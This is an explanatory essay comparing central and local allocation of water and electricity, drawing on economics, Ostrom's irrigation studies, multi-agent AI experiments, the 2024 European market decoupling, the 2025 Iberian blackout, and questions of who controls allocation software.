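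The objection about time is weak for both water and power. Soil dries over days, so weekly reports would often be fast enough, although an authority that fixes shares once a season can't use them. Power supply has to match demand continuously, which thousands of users could hardly arrange among themselves. Australia's power market engine recalculates every five minutes.

Prices work for water only if farmers hold rights they may sell and a canal connects the buyer to the seller. Prices also don't account for the needs of fish unless someone buys water for the river. On Australia's grid, the central calculation already uses prices, much as Hayek described. A generator's offer can reflect its fuel contract and the state of its turbines without the operator having to know about either.

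Meters record how much electricity a home uses, but not what it is used for. Two homes may each draw a kilowatt, one to heat a pool and the other to run an oxygen machine. The operator can ignore this difference until a shortage forces it to cut power to some homes.

### What computers change

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, was one of the planners Hayek had in mind. In the 1930s he proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In 1967 he argued that computers had made this search unnecessary because they could solve the equations for prices in less than a second. He saw the market as an old calculating device that was slow, tended to overshoot, and made some people richer and others poorer as it adjusted. He accepted that some problems would be too large for a computer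 and that planners would have to check computed forecasts against real markets.

Lange was largely right about the calculation, as modern electricity markets show. But he was answering the claim that nobody could solve so many equations, while Hayek's 1945 argument is about the numbers that go into them. A computer can solve the basin's problem instantly whether planners enter 300 for all of district B or separate values of 900 and 150, but it finds the better plan only with the separate values.

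Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, address that harder problem. They argue that AI can make local knowledge usable at the centre, for example by digitising records or learning from experts at work. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who each decide how much effort to invest. If the same logic applied to water, the headquarters would be the basin authority and the managers the farm districts.

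The model compares central with local ownership of the managers' assets. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both managers' assets together. Let α be the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to

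λ/6 under central ownership, and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership.

The fractions come from a rule that pays each party according to what it adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Central ownership always strengthens headquarters' incentive, so it is sure to be better when this condition holds. If a manager could obtain 20 percent of the value alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive for the condition to hold. Below that threshold, either arrangement could be better.

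If local knowledge can't be transferred, however, headquarters gains nothing from owning equipment that only the manager knows how to use well, so local ownership is better. This is Hayek's conclusion, which AI weakens to the extent that it makes local knowledge transferable.

AI can also increase the number of local units that headquarters can handle. If there are N similar units and headquarters can process K of them, the condition becomes

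λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 units and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can process half the units and 1.2 if it can process them all.

The argument is plausible for some of the basin's missing facts. A program could probably spot young fruit trees in aerial photographs, for example. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their historical evidence from companies. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies scheduled each shop's mixing and baking. Such examples show that central control became practical. However, a chain that misjudges its customers can lose them to a competitor, whereas farmers can't switch to another river. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions, including rare situations with little data, communication delays, and laws or preferences that keep people in charge.

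Farmers may also learn less about their land if they rely on central advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could harm everyone. People usually gain general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation together, according to MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). A farmer who stops studying her soil therefore also contributes less to what other farmers know. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if AI advice is accurate enough and people respond by learning much less themselves. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely. The result is theoretical, but it gives a central allocator a reason to keep asking farmers what they observe.

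### When reports determine shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not include misreporting among the forces they discuss. Once an authority uses people's reports to set their shares, those people have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the authority divides its 53 units of farm water between districts A and B in proportion to their requests. If both request the 50 units they want, each gets 26.5. If B requests 100, it gets 35.3 and A gets 17.7. If A then requests 100 as well, each gets 26.5 again, but the authority's estimate of farm demand is now twice the real level.

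False reports of value can do more damage. Assume again that every unit in B is worth 300. If B claims each is worth 501, the optimiser gives 50 units to B and 3 to A, and the true value of the farm water falls from 25,900 to 16,500. A can respond by claiming 502. Better software may catch some false reports, but it does not remove the incentive to make them.

One remedy is to charge each district for the loss its report causes the other. B's false claim takes 47 units that are worth 23,500 to A but only 14,100 to B, so B would lose 9,400 by lying. The charge works less well if the districts agree on their reports beforehand, and it is hard on poor users who need more water than they can afford.

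If the authority based allocations on metered past consumption instead of reports, a district that saved water would get a smaller share the next year, so farmers would have a reason to keep the pumps running.

### Farmers who run their own canals

Some irrigation communities handle these problems without a central authority or a market. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew on large studies of irrigation in Nepal to challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do. Farmers who made their own rules and penalised rule-breakers tended to grow more rice and share water more equally than farmers on government-run canals. The studies compared existing systems, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of places where farmers manage to organise.

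Ostrom (1992), in *Crafting Institutions for Self-Governing Irrigation Systems*, set out eight principles that help explain how such systems work:

- The system has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use the water.
- Each farmer's water is tied to a contribution of labour, materials or money.
- Most of the people affected by the rules can help change them.
- Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
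- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- The government accepts the users' right to organise.
- In larger systems, small groups form part of bigger ones.

Several of these principles make exaggeration less attractive. If each share of water comes with two days of canal cleaning, a farmer who claims twice as many shares must do twice as much cleaning. Neighbours can often see when someone opens a gate out of turn, and they may know roughly how much water that person's field needs.

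Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies and found good support for the design principles overall. However, *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, which covers 50 irrigation communities, reports that the principles' effectiveness depended on conditions such as the size of the watershed and the population.

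*Governing Complexity* (2017) points out that much of the research on local management concerns small or medium-sized systems. Neighbours on a village canal can watch one another, but a rancher in Wyoming can't see a canal gate in Arizona. A community can also share water fairly among its members while taking too much from people downstream. A large basin therefore needs some body above the local groups to measure the river and limit what each group takes.

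Below that level, the groups can still use what they know. The earlier estimate, that guaranteeing district B 15 units would cost 2,400, was based on a value of 300 for every unit there. If B's farmers divide the water themselves, they can give 10 units to the young trees and 5 to other crops. The farm water is then worth 28,750, which is 1,050 more than under the optimiser's plan without a guarantee. The authority gets this better result without learning about the trees, provided B's farmers agree to water them first.

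### Separate agents sharing a resource

Leaving decisions to users can waste resources even when everyone has the same accurate information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave language-model agents one computing job each and a choice of two simulated servers. In the final round of one experiment, nine jobs remained. One server could complete six and the other two. If m agents chose the larger server and b the smaller, the number of completed jobs was

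min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The agents had all seen a record showing that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 trials of one version of the experiment, every agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose that server, so only six jobs were completed and the smaller server stood idle. Sending seven jobs to the larger server and two to the smaller would have completed eight.

All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, spread the requests better in two of the models. The agents received identical prompts, so they were probably more alike than a group of farmers would be. They also faced no price that rose as a server filled up, which would discourage crowding in a market.

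*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings.

| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
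| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

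Lack of information was only part of the problem. In clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about urgency in 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 failed to get the patient an appointment in time. In the computing test, agents in larger teams often did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

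Better rules closed much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator, and sometimes reversed it. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded in 95.3 percent of cases, more than the coordinator did without those instructions. In the computing test, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. That arrangement resembles Ostrom's layers more than full central control, since each user kept a separate agent.

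The comparison also favours the coordinator because it received every user's request directly and, in the computing test, the importance that users conveyed matched how the researchers scored the jobs. A water authority can't count on either condition. None of the settings involved water or electricity.

### Reservoirs with their own controllers

Two studies of simulated reservoirs favour local control, but their comparisons have weaknesses. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence*, Fu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave each reservoir on an artificial grid its own learned controller. Each controller received its reservoir's water level, the levels of neighbouring reservoirs and a forecast. Rules inspired by flocks of starlings encouraged neighbouring controllers to coordinate without all doing the same thing.

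The system scored 89.25 on a combined measure that penalised floods, droughts and waste, compared with 82.03 for a rival method, MADDPG. The test compared two kinds of local control, because MADDPG's controllers share information only during training and then act on their own. The study nevertheless presents the 8.8 percent advantage as a gain over centralized approaches. It left tests on real river data for later work.

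Fu, Lin and Xiong (2026), in *MARLIN*, developed the approach further and did compare it with a central controller, which calculated releases for the whole network. They used data from California's Central Valley, with 25 major reservoirs, as well as artificial networks. They trained the controllers on records from 2019 to 2023 and tested them on 2024. With 15 percent noise in the measurements, the local controllers kept 91 percent of their normal performance and the central one kept 43 percent.

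The local controllers were also faster, taking 0.18 seconds per decision in a network of 1,000 reservoirs, while the central controller took about 50 seconds. This difference would rarely matter in practice, because the largest real system in the study, on the Columbia River, has 31 dams, and a reservoir operator can usually wait a minute for a calculation. The noise result is more important, but a central controller designed for unreliable measurements might have done better.

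Fu and colleagues trained their local controllers with information from the whole network and rewarded them for shared goals such as flood safety and water supply. But real irrigation districts have competing interests and may hide what they know. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that few water managers have evaluated the system.

Simulations of this kind can't test Hayek's claim about unspoken knowledge, because a simulated agent can use only information that someone has put into the program. A model of a river, for example, includes a farmer's knowledge of which field floods first or who pumps at night only if a programmer adds it.

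### Where central allocation helps

A central allocator is most useful when users strongly affect one another through a physical network, meters record the relevant information, and users know little that the meters don't record. Whether these conditions hold varies from one decision to the next, even within the same river basin.

| Decision | Physical effect on others | What instruments record | What users know beyond that |
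|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching power plants | Strong: one plant's output can overload a line that others need | Supply and demand, within minutes | Little, mainly a plant's true costs |
| Releasing water from linked dams | Strong: each release flows into the next reservoir | Lake levels and river flows | Little |
| Dividing water between farm districts | Considerable: the districts draw on one supply | Deliveries to each district | What the crops are worth and which would die without water |
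| Choosing which part of a field to irrigate | Usually weak | Some soil moisture and water use | A great deal |

The case for central control is strong for power plants and linked dams, moderate for farm districts, and weak for individual fields. A basin authority is better placed than any district to measure the river and limit total use. But districts can often divide their own shares better than the authority can, and they can trade water with each other when the authority has misjudged the water's value.

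Electricity can also move from one category to another within hours. When supply is plentiful, the operator can balance the grid without knowing why anyone uses power. In a shortage, it has to decide whom to disconnect, and meter readings don't show which homes have oxygen machines. A register of patients who depend on electricity, with doctors confirming each entry to prevent false claims, would help more than more precise meters.

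## Failures shared by everyone who depends on one system

Central control makes most sense for power plants and linked dams, but a single fault in those systems can also harm the most people. In a common failure, one fault reaches all users at once, as when the program that schedules water for a whole region crashes. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, when a power line switches off, its load shifts to another line, which then overloads. Either can disrupt even a good plan. When an optimiser makes a bad plan, such as filling a canal to the brim, every part works as designed and only the plan needs changing.

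Suppose ten irrigation districts each use a scheduling program that fails on 1 percent of days. If the programs are separate and fail independently, at least one district has trouble on almost 10 percent of days, but all ten practically never fail together. If the districts share one program, all ten fail together on 1 percent of days. The average district loses the same number of days either way, but with separate programs, a district in trouble can borrow staff or water from its neighbours.

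The size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If the average, r, is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − r) failures in total, counting the first. That is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the cascade can run through the whole system. Because r tends to rise as lines and plants operate closer to their limits, a long record of small, contained failures is weak evidence that a large one can't happen.

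### One electricity auction for much of Europe

Europe's Single Day-Ahead Coupling joins the wholesale electricity markets of many countries in one daily auction. Producers and buyers send a power exchange their offers for each hour of the following day, and grid operators state how much power the cross-border lines can carry. At noon the exchanges stop taking offers and pass them to a shared optimiser called Euphemia. It selects which offers to accept and sets how much power crosses each border, to maximise the total value of trade within the lines' limits, so traders don't have to buy line capacity separately. SDAC (2024), the operators' report on a failure that year, describes this process.

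Suppose a country needs 1,000 megawatts in one evening hour. Its own plants offer 700 megawatts at 50 euros per megawatt-hour, 200 at 120 and another 200 at 2,000, while its neighbours can send 300 at 60. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone. In an auction shared with its neighbours, the country uses its cheapest plants and the imports, and the price is 60 euros. If it has to hold its own auction without imports, it needs 100 megawatts from its most expensive plants, and the price rises to 2,000 euros.

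The bill for that hour rises from 60,000 euros to 2 million. If offers match costs, only 206,000 euros of the increase pays for running more expensive plants, and the rest is extra profit for sellers. A price spike can therefore greatly overstate the waste, but it can still ruin a buyer who has to pay it.

### The upgrade of 25 June 2024

At 10:08 on 25 June 2024, an upgrade to the auction system of the exchange EPEX SPOT went wrong, and customers lost access. Staff switched off the new feature, but the system remained too slow for traders to connect properly, according to EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024*. The table combines the exchange's account with the timeline from SDAC.

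| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | EPEX SPOT alerts the exchange coordinating that day's auction |
| 11:45 | An incident committee meets, and the exchanges postpone the closing of order books from 12:00 to 12:20 |
| 12:40 | Operators warn traders that the market may split |
| 13:05 | EPEX SPOT misses the final deadline, and operators declare a partial decoupling |
| 13:10–13:25 | The remaining exchanges reopen their order books |
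| 13:38 | EPEX SPOT's system starts responding normally |
| 14:09 | The remaining exchanges confirm their results |
| 15:06 | EPEX SPOT publishes the results of its separate auctions for central Europe and France |
| 17:40 | The Nordic and Baltic results come out |

In a partial decoupling, the shared auction runs without some exchanges' orders. The fault was in the system that collected one exchange's orders. Euphemia itself worked normally all day, so a second copy of it would not have helped.

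The fallback rules then spread the disruption to an exchange that had no fault. The Nordic and Baltic countries must trade as one region, so when EPEX SPOT's Nordic orders failed to arrive, the rules also removed Nord Pool, the region's other exchange, from the main European auction. The two exchanges held a joint regional auction that afternoon instead, which gave each Nordic price zone a single price.

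In Germany, France and several neighbouring countries, two auctions produced two prices for the same hours. The exchanges that were still coupled received all the available cross-border capacity, and EPEX SPOT's separate auctions received none. pv magazine's *Germany records highest hourly electricity price in history* reports that the German price reached 2,325.83 euros per megawatt-hour in one hour of 26 June, the country's highest on record at the time. The article describes international electricity exchange as halted, but SDAC reports that cross-border trade continued through the coupled exchanges.

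Germany's average electricity price for the week was 64 percent higher than the week before. If the average weights every hour equally, that single hour accounts for about a quarter of the increase. Grid operators also had to pay about 990,000 euros in compensation to traders who held long-term rights to use the affected lines. That sum excludes any losses to electricity buyers.

The replacement auctions for cross-border capacity worked poorly. The Joint Allocation Office, which runs them, was supposed to tell traders how much capacity they had won before the order books closed, so that they could revise their bids for power. But the first messages it received listed the wrong links, and it got the correct list only at 13:16. It published its first results at 13:27, two minutes after the order books closed, and its last at 13:59. Traders won the right to send 525 megawatts from western Denmark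 to Germany in every hour of the next day, but they used it in only four hours, and never for more than 150 megawatts.

### Preparing for a failure every 20 months

This was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 daily sessions since February 2014, or about one in 600. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 280 and one in 1,700, if such incidents occur at random. SDAC found that the incident caused no grid security problems anywhere in Europe, so the harm was financial.

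A rare failure can still justify an expensive fallback. Suppose each decoupling costs electricity buyers 20 million euros. If decoupling happens in one of every 600 daily sessions, the average loss is about 12 million euros a year. A fallback that prevented half of that loss would be worth up to 6 million euros a year.

A fallback is also harder to use when it is rarely needed. Someone who works one day in four would see a partial decoupling about once every seven years, which is not often enough to learn the procedure from experience. The exchanges had held training sessions, some with traders, and SDAC says these helped staff send most warnings on time. But in the incident committee, exchanges and grid operators still had to work out which borders fell under which fallback. A simpler rule might have worked better, even if it was less efficient, because more people could have applied it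 from memory.

Waiting for EPEX SPOT would have been risky, because one more problem could have left the whole market without results in time. Its system recovered 33 minutes after the deadline, and the exchange then gave traders about an hour to submit orders. The shared auction needed another 44 minutes from the closing of order books to the final results. A complete auction could therefore have finished at about 15:20, ten minutes before central European traders had to report their schedules to grid operators.

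By the time the official report came out a month later, operators had improved some regional instructions for starting the replacement auctions, and EPEX SPOT had improved traders' connections to its system. The exchanges and grid operators also planned to review how they communicate during incidents, and the Joint Allocation Office planned to make its staff more familiar with the different ways the market can split. These changes should reduce confusion, but they do not give an exchange a second way to collect orders if its trading system fails two hours before the deadline. Exchanges could install upgrades after the day's auction, when staff have most of a day to undo them.

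### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years in its briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel attributed the blackout to several main factors, including weak voltage control, oscillations and the disconnection of power plants.

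Voltage in a power line is a little like pressure in a pipe, and it tends to rise when the line carries less power. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, but this raised the voltage in Spain. They had also disconnected some reactors when voltage was low during the swings. By 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

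Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A solar plant absorbing 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50. When output dropped shortly after 12:32, the plants absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more. Near Granada, a transformer then tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts within two seconds after that. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and triggered more disconnections, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

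The grid had hardly any room to absorb the rise in voltage. Spain let its main grid run briefly at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with a limit of 420 in most of Europe, and some plants could disconnect above that level. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. The emergency system automatically cut off customers, as intended, but it was designed mainly for shortages of generation. Cutting off customers reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

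Portugal's power plants stayed connected during the first stage of the cascade. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, attributes this partly to better voltage control. Portugal's grid operator sent solar plants automatic instructions that took effect in real time, whereas Spain's operator emailed them and allowed a few days to carry them out. Portugal's grid still collapsed, because it was connected to Spain's, which had lost too much generation.

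### Blaming AI for the blackout

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, present the 2025 blackout as a failure of AI. They argue that forecasting and stability systems gave no early warning because the systems' data missed fast, rare disturbances and their objectives put too little weight on stability. But they don't identify any AI system running at the time. In their introduction, they cite a 2022 article to support their description of the blackout, although they cite other sources later. They also describe the trigger as the loss of about 15 gigawatts in five seconds. In the panel's account, the cascade began with losses totalling about 2.5 gigawatts over 78 seconds.

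The panel's summary of causes does not mention an AI system, and investigators have sufficiently explained the blackout without one. Spain's energy minister also ruled out a cyberattack, according to PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* (2025). Large blackouts are not new. One or two occur somewhere in the world in an average year, whatever the source of electricity, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a review from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC).

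The market used to schedule power plants may have played a smaller part. Many plants change their output at once when a new trading period begins. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that such changes on the hour have contributed to oscillations before. According to Morão, the oscillations before the blackout came during a change between 15-minute trading periods. But investigators traced the first oscillation to unstable power electronics in southern Spain, so the timing alone doesn't show that the market caused it. Power Magazine lists fast output changes driven by market schedules among the weaknesses that interacted that day.

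The panel's simulations suggest that the problem was voltage control, since a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. To blame automated allocation, an investigator would have to show that different schedules would have prevented the collapse. People made some of the decisions that left the reserve small. One plant due to help control voltage withdrew the evening before the collapse, and the grid operator chose not to replace it. On the day of the collapse, only 11 conventional plants were providing active voltage control, the fewest since the start of the year.

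Responsibility is still disputed, and assigning it was outside the panel's mandate. The Spanish government's report blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the combination of events went far beyond the single failure that the N-1 rule covers. UKERC's review describes the conditions as difficult but manageable. It also notes that some conventional plants hired to control voltage appear to have underperformed, and that Red Eléctrica had been waiting for regulators to approve new rules for renewable plants.

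heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concludes that the grid had too little automation. That is fair for the reactors, and the panel wants operators to automate them. But automatic protection devices also disconnected the plants one after another. Other automatic devices then cut the lines to France, which kept the blackout from spreading across the continent. All of these follow fixed local rules, so their record says little about a central optimiser or a learned controller.

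### From dry rivers to stopped pumps

Failures also spread from one resource to another. The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, traffic lights and telecommunications. Some power plants and local grid companies then lost their telephone links, which slowed the work of restoring electricity. Spain's main grid was fully back at about 4:00 the next morning. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without relying on public networks.

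Drought can start a slower chain of failures. The electricity a dam produces is proportional to the volume of water released multiplied by the height it falls. The Department of the Interior's 2026 cut reduced the release from Lake Powell by about a fifth, so the dam would generate about a fifth less electricity even if the lake stayed at the same height. If the height of the fall also shrinks by 5 percent, output drops by about 24 percent. Less water also reaches Lake Mead, which lowers that lake and reduces the height of the fall at the next dam.

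Water held back by dams can generate electricity later, and other power plants can usually replace the missing output at a higher cost. But drought may lead farmers to pump more groundwater, so demand for electricity can rise just as the dams produce less.

A power shortage can in turn reduce irrigation. Suppose a farm's pump has to run 22 hours a day in midsummer. One 16-hour blackout, the longest in Spain in 2025, leaves it 14 hours behind. With two spare hours a day, the pump catches up in a week. If the farm instead lost power for five hours every day, as South African households did on average in 2023, the pump would fall three hours further behind each day and be 90 hours behind after a month.

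The farm therefore copes better with one major blackout than with a month of routine cuts, as long as the soil holds enough water for a few days. A dairy can go without power for much less time because it has to keep milk cold.

### Software shared by farms and utilities

Farms that look independent may depend on the same program. Independent errors largely cancel out across many farms, as with the satellite estimates of water use, so a basin authority could cover the remainder with a small reserve. But if an error in a shared program raises water use by 10 percent on 400 farms that need 100 units of water each, they take an extra 4,000 units in total.

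Something similar happened with rooftop solar panels in Spain. Data from two makers of inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, showed many small systems switching off as voltage rose. The systems had separate owners and received no central order, but they reacted to the same signal in similar ways, so their failures were linked. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

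*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) warns that connected farm systems could spread failures through regional food supplies. Many digital farming services send field data to distant computers for analysis, so a lost connection or corrupted data could disrupt several farms at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents on an electricity grid might copy one another's behaviour and make prices unstable. Both works mostly identify possible risks, and neither measures how often such failures occur.

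Central systems also make attractive targets, because a single successful attack can affect every user. An attacker might stop a program from running or feed it false measurements. False measurements can be harder to notice, since the program keeps producing plans that look normal. Attacks that stop computers from working have already hit the food industry. Galaz and colleagues describe how ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays, forced many American meat plants to close in June 2021.

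Giving every farm or small utility its own software may not be safer. A village water company may have nobody who can install security updates, while a shared supplier can employ specialists and repair a flaw for all its customers at once. The supplier can limit the damage from mistakes by updating a few customers first and waiting before it updates the rest. Users of the shared program can also keep a simple local schedule that works without a connection.

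### Why large connected systems are still worth having

ENTSO-E's members, from 36 countries, run the largest interconnected grid in the world, according to ENTSO-E (2026). The main advantage of such a grid is that a region with too little power can draw on one with a surplus. Suppose four regions each have a daily forecast error in the balance between supply and demand, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. To cover the error on 99 percent of days, a region on its own needs a reserve of 233 megawatts, so the four need about 930 in total. If the errors are independent and power can flow freely between the regions, the combined standard deviation is only 200 megawatts, and a shared reserve of 465 megawatts gives the same protection.

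In general, n regions with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between their surprises have a combined standard deviation of

σ√[n + n(n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, the four regions need about 735 megawatts, so sharing saves only a fifth. If one heatwave affects them all equally, sharing saves nothing.

Sharing also makes the regions depend on the connection. If it fails and each region has only its quarter of the 465 megawatts, its chance of a shortage that day rises from 1 percent to 12 percent. The chance that at least one of the four runs short is about 41 percent, compared with 4 percent if each had kept a full reserve. If the connection fails one day in 600, as Europe's market coupling does, the failures add 0.02 percentage points to a region's average daily risk of a shortage. That small increase is a good argument for connecting, but it doesn't show how bad the day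 of a failure could be.

Connections can also help after a failure. Portugal lost power because of its link with Spain, but the same link helped restore its supply that evening. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power plants failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also supplied electricity.

As a compromise, the four regions could each keep 165 megawatts of reserve, or 660 in total. A region cut off from the others would then face a 5 percent chance of a shortage instead of 12 percent. While the connection worked, the shared reserve would fall short on about one day in 2,000. The regions would still need 29 percent less reserve than if each planned to manage alone.

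## Who controls the allocation

Regions that share a reserve of electricity depend on the power lines between them and on whoever operates those lines. An operator who threatens to disconnect a region therefore has a strong bargaining position. This power can do harm even when all the forecasts are accurate and the equipment works.

### Four kinds of control

Control over an allocation system consists of four powers: setting its objective, holding its data, changing its software, and issuing or blocking its orders. Control is concentrated when one body holds most of these powers and nobody else can stop it from using them. Central allocation doesn't always concentrate control. On the Colorado River, for instance, the federal government sets water releases under a published rule that seven states bargain over.

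Legal authority is the right to make a decision, and practical control is the ability to carry it out. If a public body, such as the water authority in the hypothetical basin, hires a company to run its software, the company can gain practical control while the public body keeps legal authority.

| Power | Who holds it in law | Who holds it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The authority | The authority, but only among goals the program can handle |
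| Holding the data | The authority | The company, on its own servers |
| Changing the software | The authority, by asking the company | The company |
| Issuing or blocking an order | The authority | The program, unless staff can still work the gates by hand |

In February, the authority's board votes to guarantee district B 15 units of water. The company replies that the change will take six months, and planting starts in April. Nobody at the authority can read the code, so the board can't tell whether six months is reasonable, and it approves last year's rule again. The board has kept all its legal power, but the company has in effect decided how much water B gets, perhaps without meaning to.

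Some utilities already rely on outside suppliers to adjust customers' home thermostats on hot days. Under Google's *Rush Hour Rewards Program Agreement*, the utility notifies Google, whose servers then change the temperature setting in the home. Colorado Springs Utilities' *Program Terms and Conditions* requires participants in a similar programme, which a contractor called EnergyHub helps to run, to accept the device maker's terms as well. Customers of another utility, United Power, agree to the supplier's terms "as they may be updated from time to time", according to OATI's *Smart Thermostats*. A regulator that oversees a utility may have much less say over the companies that carry out the utility's instructions. However, these contracts are not evidence of abuse, and few utilities could build such a service themselves.

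China's water ministry, by contrast, is building its own digital twins of river basins and its own AI models. It assigns the twins to forecasting, early warning, rehearsing responses and preparing plans, all of which support officials' decisions. An announcement that a twin covers a river doesn't show that officials follow its recommendations. To show that, researchers would need to compare them with the water releases officials ordered.

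A ministry with its own models depends less on suppliers, but it may hold all four powers. A province that disagrees with a simulated drought plan can't test it without the data and a copy of the model.

### Officials who can refuse

People who worry that automation concentrates power argue that it replaces officials whose cooperation rulers used to need, lets operators withhold supply from chosen users with little effort, and leaves users dependent on the operator.

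*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and offices, and that those people can question or refuse orders. An AI system under firm control would not refuse on grounds of conscience.

Suppose an order to cut off a village's water needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If software replaces all but two of them, the chance that the order is carried out rises to 81 percent.

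The same arithmetic is a reason not to rely on officials if they block lawful orders to please a friend or collect a bribe. A chain of 20 people, each with a 10 percent chance of doing that, would stop 88 percent of legitimate deliveries. Written rules can restrain officials who once acted at will, and a program that prevents any village's allocation from being cut below a minimum would restrain a minister as well. But the protection lasts only until someone changes the program, so it matters who can change it and whether anyone else would notice.

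### The California dam releases

In January 2025, after wildfires devastated parts of Los Angeles, President Trump directed federal agencies to "maximize" water deliveries in California, regardless of "contrary" state and local authority, according to Agri-Pulse. The order involved no AI, and many water managers thought it was harmful. Five days later, the Army Corps of Engineers began looking for water it could release. It chose two reservoirs in the San Joaquin Valley, Lake Kaweah and Success Lake, and opened the gates on the evening of 30 January. The flow from Success Lake rose from 105 to 990 cubic feet per second, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

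The Corps said it acted "to ensure California has water available to respond to the wildfires", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2025). But the Corps' staff had noted that the water could not reach Southern California directly. The state controls the aqueducts and would have had to pump the water through a rarely used connection. Colonel Chad Caldwell, the regional commander, recorded this in a memo, which the Los Angeles Times describes in *Water officials knew that opening dams to meet Trump's wishes was ill-advised* (2025).

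Trump announced that 5.2 billion gallons would flow out within three days. According to the memo, the Corps released about 2.5 billion gallons, or 7,700 acre-feet, before returning flows to normal on 2 February. Downey Brand's *United States Army Corps of Engineers Makes Unplanned Releases* (2025) gives a lower figure of 6,300 acre-feet.

Caldwell cited flood control procedures as the authority for the releases. According to SJV Water's *Water, water everywhere*, both lakes held water in space meant for storms, where the Corps normally lets farm districts store water in dry years. The Corps released roughly a quarter of the about 32,000 acre-feet held in that space.

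Local water managers objected that farms didn't need water in January and that a sudden surge could flood land downstream. The Corps then cut its planned flows substantially. The managers steered water into basins where it could soak into the ground. Aaron Fukuda, who runs an irrigation district there, said the water wasn't wasted, though farmers who want to use it later will have to pump it back up. Others saw the episode as reckless. Denise England, who manages flood control for the county, said farmland might well have flooded if local agencies had reacted more slowly.

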